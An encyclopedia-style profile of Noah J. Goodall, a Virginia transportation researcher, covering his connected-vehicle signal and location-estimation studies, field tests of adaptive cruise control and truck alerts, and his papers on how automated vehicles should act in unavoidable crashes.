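# Noah J. Goodall, transportation researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council

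## Education, post at the Virginia research council and committee work

Noah J. Goodall is a civil engineer and senior research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council (VTRC), the research arm of the Virginia Department of Transportation, in Charlottesville. They study traffic operations, road safety, and vehicles that communicate with one another or drive themselves. Outside highway engineering, Goodall is known mostly for papers on how an automated vehicle should behave when it cannot avoid a crash, and was among the first engineers to publish on this question, in 2014. Those papers belong to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines that act morally in new situations. In later work, Goodall tests the safety figures that vehicle manufacturers publish.

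Ethics is relevant to highway engineers because they settle much of what an automated vehicle will do in an emergency long beforehand, when they write and test its software, whereas a human driver swerves or brakes with almost no time to think. Engineers must therefore make design decisions about situations that philosophers had treated as thought experiments. Citation counts are a rough measure of the ethics papers' reach. Exaly's *Noah J Goodall* (2024), a publication list from a citation index, lists 916 citations for Goodall as of February 2024. Six papers with ethics or trolleys in their titles account for 529 of them. (In the trolley problem, someone must choose between two courses of action that each kill, with the outcomes known.) The most cited paper, with 203 citations, is about traffic signals.

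### Connected and automated vehicles

A connected vehicle exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or roadside equipment, whoever is driving. In *Traffic Signal Control with Connected Vehicles*, Goodall, Smith and Park (2013) explain what a highway agency might gain from this data. Traffic signals usually rely on point detectors, often wire loops in the pavement, which register only that a vehicle is present at one fixed spot. A connected vehicle broadcasts a standard message ten times a second with a temporary identifier and its location, speed, heading, acceleration, brake status and size. A signal controller in range can use measured speeds and queue lengths that engineers previously had to estimate.

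An automated vehicle is one whose computer controls both steering and speed for at least part of a trip. It need not be connected, since it can navigate with its own cameras and sensors without broadcasting anything, and a person can drive a connected car entirely by hand.

Engineers grade automation by level, and Goodall's papers use two different scales. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued the older one in 2013, with levels from 0 to 4, and Goodall's 2014 papers follow it. Their later papers follow the scale of SAE International, an engineering society to which Goodall belongs, with levels from 0 to 5. The two line up roughly like this:

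| What the person in the driver's seat does | Old US government scale | SAE scale |
|---|---|---|
| Drives, at most with warnings from the car | 0 | 0 |
| Drives, with help on either steering or speed | 1 | 1 |
| Watches the road continuously while the car steers and controls speed | 2 | 2 |
| May stop watching in some conditions, but must take over on request | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing, within the roads and conditions the system can handle | 4 | 4 |
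| Nothing, on any road a human could drive | 4 | 5 |

The same number can mean different things at the top of the scales. "Level 4" in a paper from 2014 suggests a car that does all the driving for a whole trip, but in a recent paper it can also mean a driverless taxi that works in only one city.

For crash statistics, the more important boundary is the lower one, between Levels 2 and 3. In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, Goodall (2024) describes Level 2 as combined control of steering and speed that still requires continuous oversight by a human driver, and gives Tesla's Autopilot as an example. Levels 3 to 5 don't require that oversight in at least some situations. Goodall somewhat loosely calls Level 2 technology an "automated driving system", a term that SAE reserves for Level 3 and above.

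### Training

Goodall earned a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate in civil engineering at the University of Virginia, according to *Noah J. Goodall, Ph.D., P.E*, their official profile at the Virginia Transportation Research Council. They received the doctorate in 2013. The Mid-Atlantic Universities Transportation Center, a regional consortium of universities, named Goodall its student of the year in 2009, and Goodall took fourth place in the University of Virginia's engineering research symposium in 2011.

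Goodall's link with the state highway department dates from the same period. The first report on VTRC's list of Goodall's work is a 2009 study on preparing for "Vehicle Infrastructure Integration", an early name for connected vehicles. Goodall wrote the 2013 signal paper with Brian L. Smith and Byungkyu (Brian) Park of the University of Virginia, and the paper lists the university as Goodall's affiliation too. The university's record of a poster with the same title (Goodall, Smith and Park, 2013) lists Goodall at VTRC instead. The poster was for a national meeting that January, so Goodall was apparently at VTRC by the end of the doctorate, or close to it.

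Goodall is also a licensed professional engineer (P.E.) in Virginia. The license allows an engineer to approve engineering plans and take legal responsibility for them. It has no bearing on the ethics papers, but it shows that Goodall is a practicing member of the profession whose ways of thinking those papers draw on.

Noah Goodall shares a surname with Jonathan L. Goodall, also a civil engineer, at the University of Virginia. Jennifer McManamay, writing for the university's engineering school, describes Jonathan Goodall's specialty as hydroinformatics and their concern as flooding in low-lying places such as Hampton Roads. The two engineers are easy to confuse because Jonathan Goodall also co-authored a 2020 Virginia Transportation Research Council report on climate change in the design of bridges and culverts.

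### The council and the post

The state highway department created a research section in 1944 with $20,000. In late 1948 it agreed with the University of Virginia to set up a joint research unit, which opened in the engineering school the following year. According to the Virginia Transportation Research Council's own history, the early researchers worked mainly on road materials, and the mission widened in the late 1960s to include traffic management and safety. The present name dates from 1987. For a time in the 2010s the council was called the Virginia Center for Transportation Innovation and Research (VCTIR), the name on Goodall's 2014 papers.

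*Partnerships*, the Virginia Transportation Research Council's account of its sponsors and affiliations, describes the council as a division of the Virginia Department of Transportation whose research deals predominantly with the needs of the department's operating units and districts. Those units make their needs known mainly through advisory committees, all of which include staff of the Federal Highway Administration, which also supports the council. The council stands on university grounds, as the department's *The Virginia Transportation Research Council celebrates 75 years* notes, and the university's Center for Transportation Studies uses its laboratories and library. The case study *Virginia Transportation Research Council* reports that many undergraduates work there as interns, part-time in term and full-time in summer, and also describes department employees who take a master's degree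 at the university early in their careers. Goodall's move from the university's degree programs to the council was therefore a common one.

The two institutions also share projects with other states. In a pooled fund study, several transportation agencies jointly fund research they all need. One such study, on cooperative transportation systems, sponsored the signal-control work that Goodall, Smith and Park presented in 2013.

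The Virginia Department of Transportation's *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from spring 2025, gives a fair idea of what a research scientist at the council does. The opening was on the Safety, Operations, and Traffic Engineering team, the area under which the council files Goodall's work on clearing crashes from the road. The department wanted someone to conceive, plan and direct several research projects at once "with limited administrative supervision", and to help put the results into practice. The scientist would also review colleagues' reports, give technical help to state and federal officials, write for professional journals and take part in research committees.

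The state highway department expects its scientists to write for journals as well as for its own engineers, and it gives them considerable freedom to generate ideas. This helps explain why Goodall has published papers there on the morality of crashes. Goodall's reports for the council address practical transportation problems, such as the cost of congestion after crashes, collision warnings on transit buses, the workload of control-room operators and the usefulness of electric pickup trucks.

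The September 2025 issue of the Virginia Transportation Research Council's newsletter, *In Motion*, summarizes a report by Goodall and C-L. Lan on safety alerts that reach truck drivers through devices in the cab. Under external publications, it lists two journal articles by Goodall alone, one comparing databases of crashes that involve driving automation and the other on large-area emergency lockdowns with automated driving systems.

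Goodall signed the 2014 papers as a research scientist and has since become a senior research scientist. The council, Goodall's employer, gave them its Horizon Award in 2013 and its Director's Award in 2021 and 2025. In 2025 it also gave Goodall and Lan the Jack H. Dillard Best Paper Award for the truck-alert study, which was applied work for the highway department. This was the only one of these awards given for a specific piece of work. Recognition for Goodall's writing on ethics has come from outside the council, beginning with the best poster prize at a 2013 national workshop on road vehicle automation.

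### Committee work

That workshop was an event of the Transportation Research Board (TRB), the part of the US National Academies that runs expert committees, meetings and a journal on transportation. Standing committees do much of the board's work. Their members draft statements of problems that need research, review papers and recommend which to publish or present, and organize sessions at the annual meeting. TRB states that members have no authority to speak for it or advise government agencies, so they have some influence over what the field studies and publishes but none over regulation. Members serve three-year terms, up to three in a row, according to TRB's *Committee Members*.

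Goodall has been a member of the board's Standing Committee on Traffic Incident and Emergency Operations Management (ACF16) since 2025. A traffic incident is anything unplanned that obstructs a road, such as a crash, a breakdown or spilled cargo. The Virginia Transportation Research Council's *Traffic Incident Management*, a project description for one of Goodall's reports, estimates that incidents cause about a quarter of all congestion on US highways. The people who deal with them come from many organizations, and so do the committee's members. An official of the New York State Department of Transportation chairs the committee, and the roster on the National Academies' *Standing Technical Committee on Traffic Incident and Emergency Operations Management (ACF16)* page includes members from consulting firms, Purdue University, the federal vehicle safety regulator and the national association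 of state emergency medical officials.

In his other national role, Goodall sits on the project panel for an Electric Vehicle Fire Mitigation and Response Toolkit, project 20-132 of the National Cooperative Highway Research Program. State transportation departments pay into this program, committees of the national association of state highway officials choose the problems it studies, and TRB administers it. A project panel typically writes the brief for a study, picks the contractor and reviews the results. Electric vehicle fires are a problem for road crews because a damaged lithium-ion battery can burn for a long time and reignite after firefighters put it out. Goodall has written a report for Virginia on how to manage such emergencies.

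Both appointments fit Goodall's research on transportation agency operations, and neither body deals with machine ethics. Goodall has published on clearing traffic incidents quickly and on what incidents cost. Their current project at the council concerns incidents in managed lanes, which an agency controls through tolls or rules on who may enter.

### CET Research

Goodall published the note on Tesla's crash rates under a different affiliation, CET Research, LLC, first as a preprint in November 2023 and then in a journal in August 2024. In it Goodall reports no external funding and declares having served as a paid expert witness for the plaintiffs in litigation against Tesla. That interest is relevant because the note is critical of how Tesla revised its figures. But the figures are Tesla's own, and the earlier versions remain in archived copies of the company's web pages, so readers can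 repeat the analysis.

Goodall's two affiliations do not divide neatly by subject. VTRC lists their article on crash databases among its staff's external publications, but the Tesla note cites an earlier version of that article and deals with the same shortage of data. The people Goodall thanks for reviewing drafts of the note include council colleagues Justice Appiah, who leads a VTRC project on forecasting holiday congestion, and Michael Fontaine, the associate director for safety, operations and traffic engineering.

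## Simulations and field tests for a highway agency

For VTRC, Goodall has simulated technology that few vehicles yet have and tested equipment already in use. The best-known piece of this work is his 2013 signal-control paper with Smith and Park, which Exaly listed with only four more citations than a 2014 paper on crash ethics.

The signal work began as a University of Virginia team project. In *Development of New Traffic Control Signal Algorithms under IntelliDrive*, Smith, Venkatanarayana and colleagues (2010) described three ways to run signals with data from connected vehicles. One was the predictive microscopic simulation algorithm (PMSA), which the 2013 paper tests.

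### A signal that simulates the next 15 seconds

On a busy main road, signals commonly run a "coordinated-actuated" plan. Engineers set a repeating cycle from past traffic counts and time neighboring signals so that groups of cars meet successive greens. Detectors in the road then shorten or skip a green when nobody is there to use it. PMSA has no cycle, detectors or stored counts. It chooses among phases, meaning pairs of movements that can safely have a green light together, such as two opposing left turns. A decision goes like this:

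1. The controller collects the position, heading and speed of every equipped vehicle within 300 meters. At 45 mph, the speed of the test road, a car covers that distance in 15 seconds.
2. It places copies of these vehicles in a model of the intersection, using VISSIM, a commercial program that simulates each car individually. A car's lane usually shows which way it will turn. Further back, the algorithm assumes that half the cars in the lane nearest a turning lane will move into it.
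3. It runs the model 15 seconds ahead, once for each phase it could switch to and once for leaving the lights alone. The runs include the four seconds of amber and two of red that a change costs.
4. It adds up the delay to all the simulated vehicles in each run and selects the phase with the lowest total.
5. The green lasts as long as the simulated vehicles in one movement need to clear, but at least 5 seconds and at most 15 before the next decision.

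Two rules limit these choices. No movement may wait at red for more than 120 seconds, and a queue that comes within 40 feet of blocking another lane gets priority at the next decision. The controller does not communicate with neighboring signals. To protect drivers' privacy, it discards all vehicle data once it selects a phase.

Goodall and colleagues also tried minimizing a weighted sum, *αd + βa + γs*, where *d* is delay, *a* is braking (a stand-in for emissions), *s* is stops, and the weights add up to 1. No combination of weights significantly improved on minimizing delay alone, and weighting braking heavily made the results worse.

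The researchers simulated four signals on US 50 in Chantilly, Virginia, using a calibrated model and weekday afternoon traffic counts from 2003. They ran each case ten times for 30 simulated minutes. The baseline was a coordinated-actuated plan with a 120-second cycle, which they had optimized for the exact test traffic in Synchro, a standard signal-timing program. They also tested two cases with traffic the plan wasn't optimized for. In one, 30% more traffic entered from the west, as if drivers were avoiding a crash on a parallel road. In the other, traffic had grown by 3% a year for ten years since the plan was made.

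The table gives the change in average delay under PMSA at each penetration rate, the share of vehicles with the equipment.

| Competing plan | Its delay per vehicle | 10% equipped | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for current traffic | 49.7 s | +8.9% | −5.2% | −8.9% | −2.7% (not significant) |
| Same plan, surge from the west | 55.2 s | +5.8% | −10.5% | −13.7% | −9.7% |
| Ten years out of date | 52.1 s | +3.8% | −9.7% | −13.2% | −7.2% |

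When only one vehicle in ten was equipped, PMSA could not detect the other nine. It performed worse in every comparison and caused 20% more stops than the optimized plan. It reduced delay when at least 25% of vehicles were equipped, though at 25% it still caused 5% more stops than the optimized plan. Ten years without an update added only 2.4 seconds per vehicle to the out-of-date plan, so about two-thirds of PMSA's best improvement over that plan would also have appeared against an up-to-date one.

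The amount of traffic mattered more than the age of the plan. With every vehicle equipped, PMSA reduced delay by 26.6% when the intersections were at about 45% of capacity and by 12.1% at 60%. At 75% the difference was not significant. At 90% delay fell by 4.6%, but stops rose by 23%. The algorithm thus helped least in heavy traffic, when a highway agency most needs to reduce delay. Although leaving out pedestrians would be hard to justify on a city street, Goodall and colleagues did so here because there were few on this road and a crossing often needed more than 60 seconds, far beyond the 15 seconds the algorithm looks ahead.

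### Estimating where the other vehicles are

The poor result at 10% is a practical problem because vehicle fleets change slowly. *Real-Time Prediction of Vehicle Locations in a Connected Vehicle Environment* (Goodall, 2013) cites a federal estimate that it would take nine years for half the vehicles on the road to have the equipment, even if the government required it in every new one. The report examines whether the behavior of a few equipped vehicles can be used to locate some of the unequipped ones. A later report by Goodall, listed by the Virginia Transportation Research Council, covers data and methods for estimating the shares of vehicles that are connected and automated.

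On roads with signals, the algorithm uses gaps between equipped cars in a stopped queue to estimate where other cars are. A car and the space in front of it take up about 7.25 meters, so if the front bumpers of two equipped cars are 14.5 meters or more apart, there is probably another car between them. The algorithm adds that car to a running simulation, where it drives on when the queue moves. If a real equipped vehicle reports being in the same place, the algorithm deletes the estimated car.

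Freeway traffic rarely stops, so there the algorithm looks for unexplained slowness. Every second it calculates how hard each equipped vehicle should be accelerating, given the vehicles it knows to be ahead. For this it uses the Wiedemann model, a set of equations for how drivers follow one another. If the actual acceleration falls short by more than 1.96 m/s², a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, the algorithm assumes that an undetected vehicle is in the way. It estimates that vehicle's speed as

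*v*(hidden) = *v* + 0.162*a*,

where *v* and *a* are the speed and acceleration of the equipped vehicle behind it, in meters and seconds. Suppose a car is traveling at 15 m/s with the next known vehicle 100 meters ahead and pulling away. The model predicts that the car will accelerate at about 2.2 m/s², but it is braking at 1 m/s². The algorithm therefore inserts a car less than 20 meters ahead of it, moving at 14.84 m/s.

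Goodall and his coauthors tested the freeway method on half an hour of recorded traffic from a 500-meter stretch of I-80 in Emeryville, California, where video had captured every vehicle's position ten times a second. They hid a random share of the vehicles and had the algorithm find them. To score it, they devised an "effective penetration rate", which is the number of equipped vehicles plus correct guesses minus wrong guesses, divided by the total number of vehicles on the road. If 70 of 100 vehicles are equipped and the algorithm makes ten correct guesses and five wrong ones, the rate rises from 70% to 75%.

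The score depends heavily on how close a guess must be. If a guess within 10 meters counted as correct, a true rate of 10% became an effective 31.8%, and 20% became 48.7%. At 3 meters, the 10% fell to 4.9%, because wrong guesses outnumbered right ones. Even with all 2,460 vehicles equipped and none left to find, the method inserted 116,820 phantom vehicles, most of them for a second or two. This happened because drivers in congestion often slow down for reasons the model does not cover. Goodall dealt with much of this by ignoring any estimate that lasted less than a second.

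On the simulated US 50, correct guesses outnumbered wrong ones at most penetration rates once the tolerance reached about 7 meters, and the method worked best within 150 meters of a signal. At 10% penetration, it reduced the average error in counting queued vehicles from 5.8 to 4.2. When Goodall supplied these estimates to PMSA, delay at 10% penetration fell from 54.1 to 51.6 seconds in the better of two versions, still higher than the 49.7 seconds with ordinary signals on the same road. At 25% penetration, the estimates cut delay by about 4%.

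When every vehicle was equipped, the estimates raised delay by 9%. Goodall suggests that in heavy traffic PMSA rarely gives quiet side streets a green until they reach the 120-second limit, at which point it behaves like a fixed, uncoordinated plan. He suggests that phantom cars make this more likely. This behavior might also explain why PMSA alone did worse with all vehicles equipped than with half, which the signal paper does not explain.

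Both methods also appeared in journal articles. *Microscopic Estimation of Freeway Vehicle Positions from the Behavior of Connected Vehicles* (Goodall, Smith and Park, 2014; printed in a 2016 issue) describes the freeway method. *Microscopic Estimation of Arterial Vehicle Positions in a Low-Penetration-Rate Connected Vehicle Environment* (Goodall, Park and Smith, 2014) describes the method for roads with signals.

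### Measurements on real roads

The signal study had to be simulated because no agency could have put connected equipment in half the cars on the real US 50. Simulation also let the researchers send the same volume of traffic through the same intersections and change only the signal logic, so they could attribute the difference in delay to the signals. However, VISSIM moves its simulated cars using equations from a version of the Wiedemann model, and the location estimates rely on that model too, so Goodall calls the US 50 test "somewhat of a best case scenario". A field test can show that the equations are wrong, but it is much worse at isolating a cause because traffic varies from one test to the next.

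In *Car-following Characteristics of Adaptive Cruise Control from Empirical Data*, Goodall and Lan (2020) used a field test to study how cars with adaptive cruise control follow other vehicles. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set time gap behind the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. Highway planners want to know how computer-driven cars will change road capacity, but manufacturers treat the details of such systems as trade secrets, and most earlier studies had assumed how they behave.

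Goodall and Chien-Lun Lan, a colleague at the council, drove a 2017 Audi Q7 in ordinary traffic on highways and roads with traffic lights. They left its adaptive cruise control on the default following gap of 1.8 seconds. A laser scanner on a tripod inside the car measured the distance to the vehicle ahead about three times a second, a smartphone recorded speed once a second, and cameras filmed the road and dashboard.

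In most stops, the Audi halted about 3.65 meters behind the car in front. In six starts from a queue, it began to move an average of 1.59 seconds after the car ahead, a little quicker than the two seconds traffic engineers usually assume. On an empty road, its average acceleration peaked at 2.66 m/s², above the 2.0 m/s² maximum in the international standard for these systems. It usually braked gently, with 98% of decelerations milder than 2 m/s².

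The researchers then compared the car with the Intelligent Driver Model, which many studies use for adaptive cruise control. It sets acceleration at

*a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²], with *s*\* = *s*₀ + max(0, *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / 2√(*ab*)).

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed it is set to, *s* the actual gap and *s*\* the desired gap. The desired gap starts from the standstill distance *s*₀ and increases with speed, with the time setting *T* and with the rate Δ*v* at which the car is closing on the one ahead. The constants *a* and *b* are the maximum acceleration and the comfortable braking rate. When the gap is long, the last term is close to zero and the car speeds up. As the gap shrinks, that term grows until the car brakes. Goodall and Lan had to correct the formula first, because one published version omitted the "max" and another omitted the square.

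They took the model's constants from the Audi, its manual, the standard and earlier studies, then compared the model with 30 seconds of driving in which the car slowed from 22.2 to 5 m/s behind a queue. The model braked at 4 m/s² when the gap was still almost three seconds, while the real car let the gap shrink to 1.3 seconds before braking. A version of the model with a correction for overcautious braking also braked too early, and most adjustments that improved the braking made the acceleration less accurate. A standard model can therefore wrongly predict how these cars approach a queue, though the evidence comes from a single episode with one car on one setting.

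The paper also proposes VISSIM settings for such a car, which would let highway agencies reuse the road models they already own. Five of the ten settings come from the Audi, four from earlier literature and one from the international standard. Goodall and Lan checked the settings against the Audi only for acceleration on an empty road, so the simulated car's behavior when following another vehicle remains untested.

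### Warnings to truck and bus drivers

The truck study that won the council's paper award in 2025 was meant to help the Virginia Department of Transportation decide whether to keep paying for a driver warning service. The department pays $228,453 a year to Drivewyze, whose app helps truck drivers bypass weigh stations. In return, the app warns drivers of congestion and "dangerous slowdowns" ahead. In *Evaluation of A Truck In-Cab Alert System*, Goodall and Lan (2025) set out to find how many trucks receive these warnings and what drivers do next.

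For the first question, they compared the state's truck counts at fixed stations with the number of trucks that received alerts issued within 7.5 miles either side of each station. For the second, they used second-by-second speeds and positions for up to five minutes after each alert, from parts of 2023 and 2024. They also interviewed six other agencies that buy the service and two large trucking companies. To check that alerts were delivered, they drove through alert zones with the app running, mainly zones for low bridges because their locations are fixed, unlike those of traffic jams.

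The alerts reached 6% to 12% of commercial vehicles on Virginia's interstates. A congestion alert typically went to two to seven trucks, and a slowdown alert to one or two. More than 91% of trucks kept their speed for the first ten seconds after an alert, and speed reductions became more pronounced after that. Trucks already traveling at 50 to 55 mph slowed more often than faster ones.

The effect of a congestion alert is hard to isolate in a field test, because a driver who slows after one is usually approaching congestion and would probably have slowed anyway. The Virginia Transportation Research Council's *Evaluation of A Truck In-Cab Alert System* (2025) uses speed records that start when the alert arrives and cover only trucks that received one, so they offer no direct comparison with drivers who had no warning. According to its summary, it is unclear whether the alert or the surrounding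 traffic caused the slowing.

Goodall and Lan nevertheless recommend that the department continue the service and look for other states to share the cost. They calculate that it would pay for itself if it prevented one injury crash every 17 months, which at the contract price values an injury crash at roughly $324,000. That is a low target, since Virginia has about 3,000 tractor-trailer crashes a year. The recommendation is reasonable because the service is inexpensive and would need to prevent so few crashes, but the speed data cannot establish that the alerts prevent any.

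Too many warnings can also be a problem. The Virginia Transportation Research Council's *Evaluation of a Transit Bus Collision Avoidance Warning System in Virginia* (2022) covers a Virginia trial of camera-based collision warnings on up to 50 transit buses. After the trial, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *To Reduce Excessive Nuisance Alerts Generated by Transit Vehicle Collision Avoidance Warning Systems* (2022) advised adjusting the system's sensitivity by location on routes that pass through both crowded and quiet areas.

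The two newest reports on the Virginia Transportation Research Council's list are from 2026. One is Goodall's evaluation of electric pickup trucks, which uses field test data, and the other is the report on electric vehicle emergencies.

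## Arguments about how an automated vehicle should crash

Goodall's traffic studies measure what vehicles do. In 2013, Goodall also took up the question of what an automated vehicle should do when every path open to it ends in a crash, which measurement can't settle. The earliest dated piece is a poster, *Ethical Decision Making in Automated Vehicles During Unavoidable Crashes* (Goodall, 2013), for TRB's second workshop on road vehicle automation that July. This poster very probably won Goodall the workshop's prize. The Virginia Transportation Research Council lists the award without a title, but the University of Virginia's archive ties this poster to the event.

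Gary Marcus, a psychologist, had already raised the question on *The New Yorker*'s blog in November 2012. In his first paper on crash ethics, Goodall credits Marcus with the main example and notes that he consulted the post on March 8, 2013, four months before the workshop. He also thanks Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who was writing about the same problem, for reviewing a draft. The nearest thing to Goodall's own account of how he came to the subject is a timeline in *Risk Management* (Goodall, 2017), the slides for a talk at the University of Southampton. The timeline starts with Google's self-driving cars in October 2010 and goes on to Marcus and to Goodall's own paper, but gives no personal reason for taking up the subject.

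### The bus on the bridge

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) argues that automated vehicles will almost certainly crash, even with perfect equipment, that some of their decisions before a crash will have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to put human morals into software. Goodall knew of no earlier published research on how a highly automated vehicle should crash.

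To support the first claim, Goodall describes a car waiting at a red light with vehicles on all sides while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Better sensors would not help, because the car has nowhere to go. The car also cannot rely on a person to take over. At 100 km/h, US highway design guidance allows drivers 200 to 400 meters, or roughly 7 to 14 seconds, to notice and respond to something unusual. Few crashes allow that much time, so the computer will often be in charge.

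The moral component appears in the example adapted from Marcus. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can:

- **A.** swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself;
- **B.** hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash involving both vehicles;
- **C.** try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course (unlikely) and causes a severe offset collision if it does not.

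To compare them, Goodall proposes a "primitive" formula:

*f*(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) P(*x*|*X*).

Here *X* is the set of possible outcomes of a path, *s*(*x*) is the severity of outcome *x*, and P(*x*|*X*) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path. For each path, the car multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. It then takes the path with the lowest total.

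Goodall gives no scores, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose a severe crash scores 100, a moderate one 40 and no crash 0, and the bus has a 90% chance of staying in the wrong lane. Then A scores 100, B scores 40 and C scores 90, so the car should hit the bus. If that chance dropped below 40%, C would have the lowest score. But suppose the bus is full and the severity score includes its passengers. With the same probabilities as before, B and C might then both score above 100, and the car should drive off the bridge.

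The probabilities are harder to compute, but Goodall calls severity the morally difficult part of the formula because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale and decide how much each person's injuries count.

Fixed rules would not avoid the problem. Goodall considers Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A car programmed to follow this law literally would not brake hard to avoid a collision, because hard braking can cause whiplash. It might not drive at all. Engineers could add rules for such cases, but they could never cover every case, and somebody would have to decide what the car on the bridge should do if the bus were empty or carried three children.

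A car that minimizes total harm can always choose how to crash, but its choice is sometimes unfair. If it must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. This shifts risk from riders who don't wear helmets to those who do. Goodall also cites findings that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a similar crash, and a woman 28% more likely than a man of similar age. A car that could estimate age and sex from faces could use those figures to choose whom to hit. These examples show that total expected harm can't be the only criterion, but a car could still calculate harm if engineers withheld facts such as helmet use and age.

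Goodall's own proposal combines methods in three phases:

1. **Agreed rules.** Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists openly settle on principles such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and protecting vulnerable road users foremost. A separate safety measure decides between similar outcomes. If the rules conflict or don't apply, the car brakes and evades.
2. **Learning within the rules.** People score possible responses to simulated and recorded crashes, without the time pressure of a real one. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, trains on those scores and handles cases the rules miss. The rules remain as limits.
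3. **Explanation.** The software states the reasons for its decisions in plain language, so that investigators can find and correct mistakes.

The third phase addresses a danger that Goodall sees in the second. A neural network produces no explanation for its choices, and a manufacturer has a commercial reason to favor its own customers. It might take years of crash statistics to show that vehicles protect their own occupants too much. The first phase also has a problem. It rewards minimizing overall damage, which Goodall has just criticized, and relies on the agreed rules to prevent unfair results, but none of the rules Goodall lists would protect the helmeted rider.

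### Objections to the whole subject

Many engineers doubted that the ethics of automated vehicle crashes needed study. In the book chapter *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014), Goodall replies to nine objections, including the claim that crashes requiring hard moral choices are extremely rare. Goodall answers that drivers make an ethical choice whenever they shift risk from one person to another, such as by edging over the center line to give a cyclist more room. Such choices are common, and in one respect they are harder than the trolley problem, because nobody knows the outcomes in advance.

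Another objection is that the car can simply obey the law. Goodall borrows a case from Lin in which a branch blocks the lane and the road is otherwise clear. A sensible driver would cross the double yellow line to get around the branch, while a strictly law-abiding car would wait for someone to remove it. Legislators could write an exception, but a computer would then need exact definitions of "obstruction" and "safe".

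Goodall considers perhaps the strongest objection to be that automation will save lives, so any research that delays it will lead to more deaths. Goodall replies that the public might reject a drop in total deaths if fewer people died in cars but more cyclists were killed. People also fear some risks out of proportion to their size, so carmakers need public trust for the technology to spread at all. Goodall adds that the safety benefit was still speculative, since no automated vehicle had driven enough miles to prove it. This last argument was bound to weaken as the miles accumulated, but the point about who bears the risk would apply even to a very safe fleet.

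### The car that could shield a pedestrian

*Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014), a conference paper from September of that year, describes an automated car that, unlike the one in the bridge case, can escape danger. The car has stopped in front of a crosswalk when its sensors detect a distracted driver approaching from behind at 30 mph. It can avoid the collision by pulling into the next lane, but the other driver may then continue into the crosswalk and hit a pedestrian. If the automated car stays where it is, it will absorb much of the impact, and its passenger is far better protected than someone on foot.

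US common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. The exceptions include parents, lifeguards and people who caused the danger, and none of them covers this car. Many countries in Europe and Latin America penalize people who fail to help. A utilitarian, who judges an act by its total benefit, would keep the car in place, even if saving the pedestrian's life left the passenger quadriplegic. Goodall expects most people to find that unacceptable, because the passenger did nothing wrong. An ethics of duties might require a rescue only when the harm to the rescuer is "comparable" to the harm the victim faces, but nobody has defined "comparable" precisely enough for software.

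Goodall also considers having cars follow public opinion, varying their responses in proportion to people's stated preferences. But survey respondents have valued older pedestrians' lives less, and a car that did the same would violate the ban on age discrimination in the engineering profession's code of ethics. He reaches no conclusion about the pedestrian. His firmest recommendation is that if society wants cars to accept small risks for others, regulators will have to check that manufacturers don't quietly program them to avoid those risks.

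### From trolley problems to risk management

By 2016 the trolley problem dominated press coverage of automated vehicles. Goodall thought this was harming the subject, because critics could dismiss all of vehicle ethics by pointing out that real drivers rarely have to choose between two certain deaths. He still valued such cases for finding flaws in simple policies. *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016), an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, uses one to argue against a policy of avoiding pedestrians at all costs. In a two-lane tunnel, a car with that policy would swerve away from a pedestrian into an oncoming bus full of people. The example also counts against a strict reading of Goodall's own 2014 rule that vulnerable road users come first.

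Goodall turned to risk management for everyday decisions. It treats a risk as the size of a possible harm multiplied by its likelihood. The calculation is the same as in the 2014 formula, but it now includes benefits and applies to the whole trip. A Google patent from the period describes a car stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Changing lanes would show whether the truck is waiting at a red light or has broken down, but the sensors have a small chance of having missed a car in that lane. The software gives each outcome a probability and a positive or negative value, multiplies the two, and adds the results. The car changes lanes if the benefits exceed the drawbacks by a reasonable margin.

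Routine choices of this kind have ethical consequences because a manufacturer repeats them across a fleet. A typical lane is 3.5 meters wide and a car about 1.8, so the software must set the car's position in the lane. Another Google patent describes a car that moves slightly toward the smaller vehicle when it is between a large truck and a small car. Many human drivers do the same, and it probably lowers the total risk. But if every automated car did it, people in small cars would have more crashes because of their cars' size, without having been asked.

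An engineer who chooses a following distance also trades safety against road capacity. Drivers in many places are legally expected to be able to stop within the distance they can see. In the Southampton slides, Goodall cites estimates that one reading of this doctrine implies gaps of 2.2 to 2.6 seconds and about 1,370 vehicles per lane per hour, while a looser reading allows gaps of 0.3 to 0.9 seconds and about 4,110 vehicles.

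Risk management could score the severity of a crash using the dollar values that governments already assign to injuries and deaths. The slides give the US Department of Transportation's "value of a statistical life" as $9.6 million, with $28,800 for a minor injury and $5.7 million for a critical one. Goodall warned in 2016 against using these figures carelessly. The value of a statistical life is what it is worth spending to remove small risks spread over many people, such as a 1% risk of death for each of 100 people. It is not a price for killing a particular person, and nobody uses it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. Goodall suggested that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain, so that one certain death would count for more than a 1% risk to each of 100 people. Simply adding up the risks treats the two as equal.

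Good data can also lead to bad results. In the *Spectrum* article, Goodall imagines software that uses past legal settlements to decide how much room to give pedestrians in each district. If injured people in poor neighborhoods had settled for less, the cars would pass closer to pedestrians there. He still calls vehicle ethics "a solvable problem", because doctors already allocate donated organs by imperfect but defensible criteria.

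In the slides, Goodall says that engineers and other experts should set the probabilities, and that elected officials, regulators and juries should set the magnitudes. He also notes that the US government asked developers to consider ethics in its 2016 guidelines but dropped the request in 2017, which left any specific standards to industry. Companies were therefore making the judgments that Goodall did not want engineers to make.

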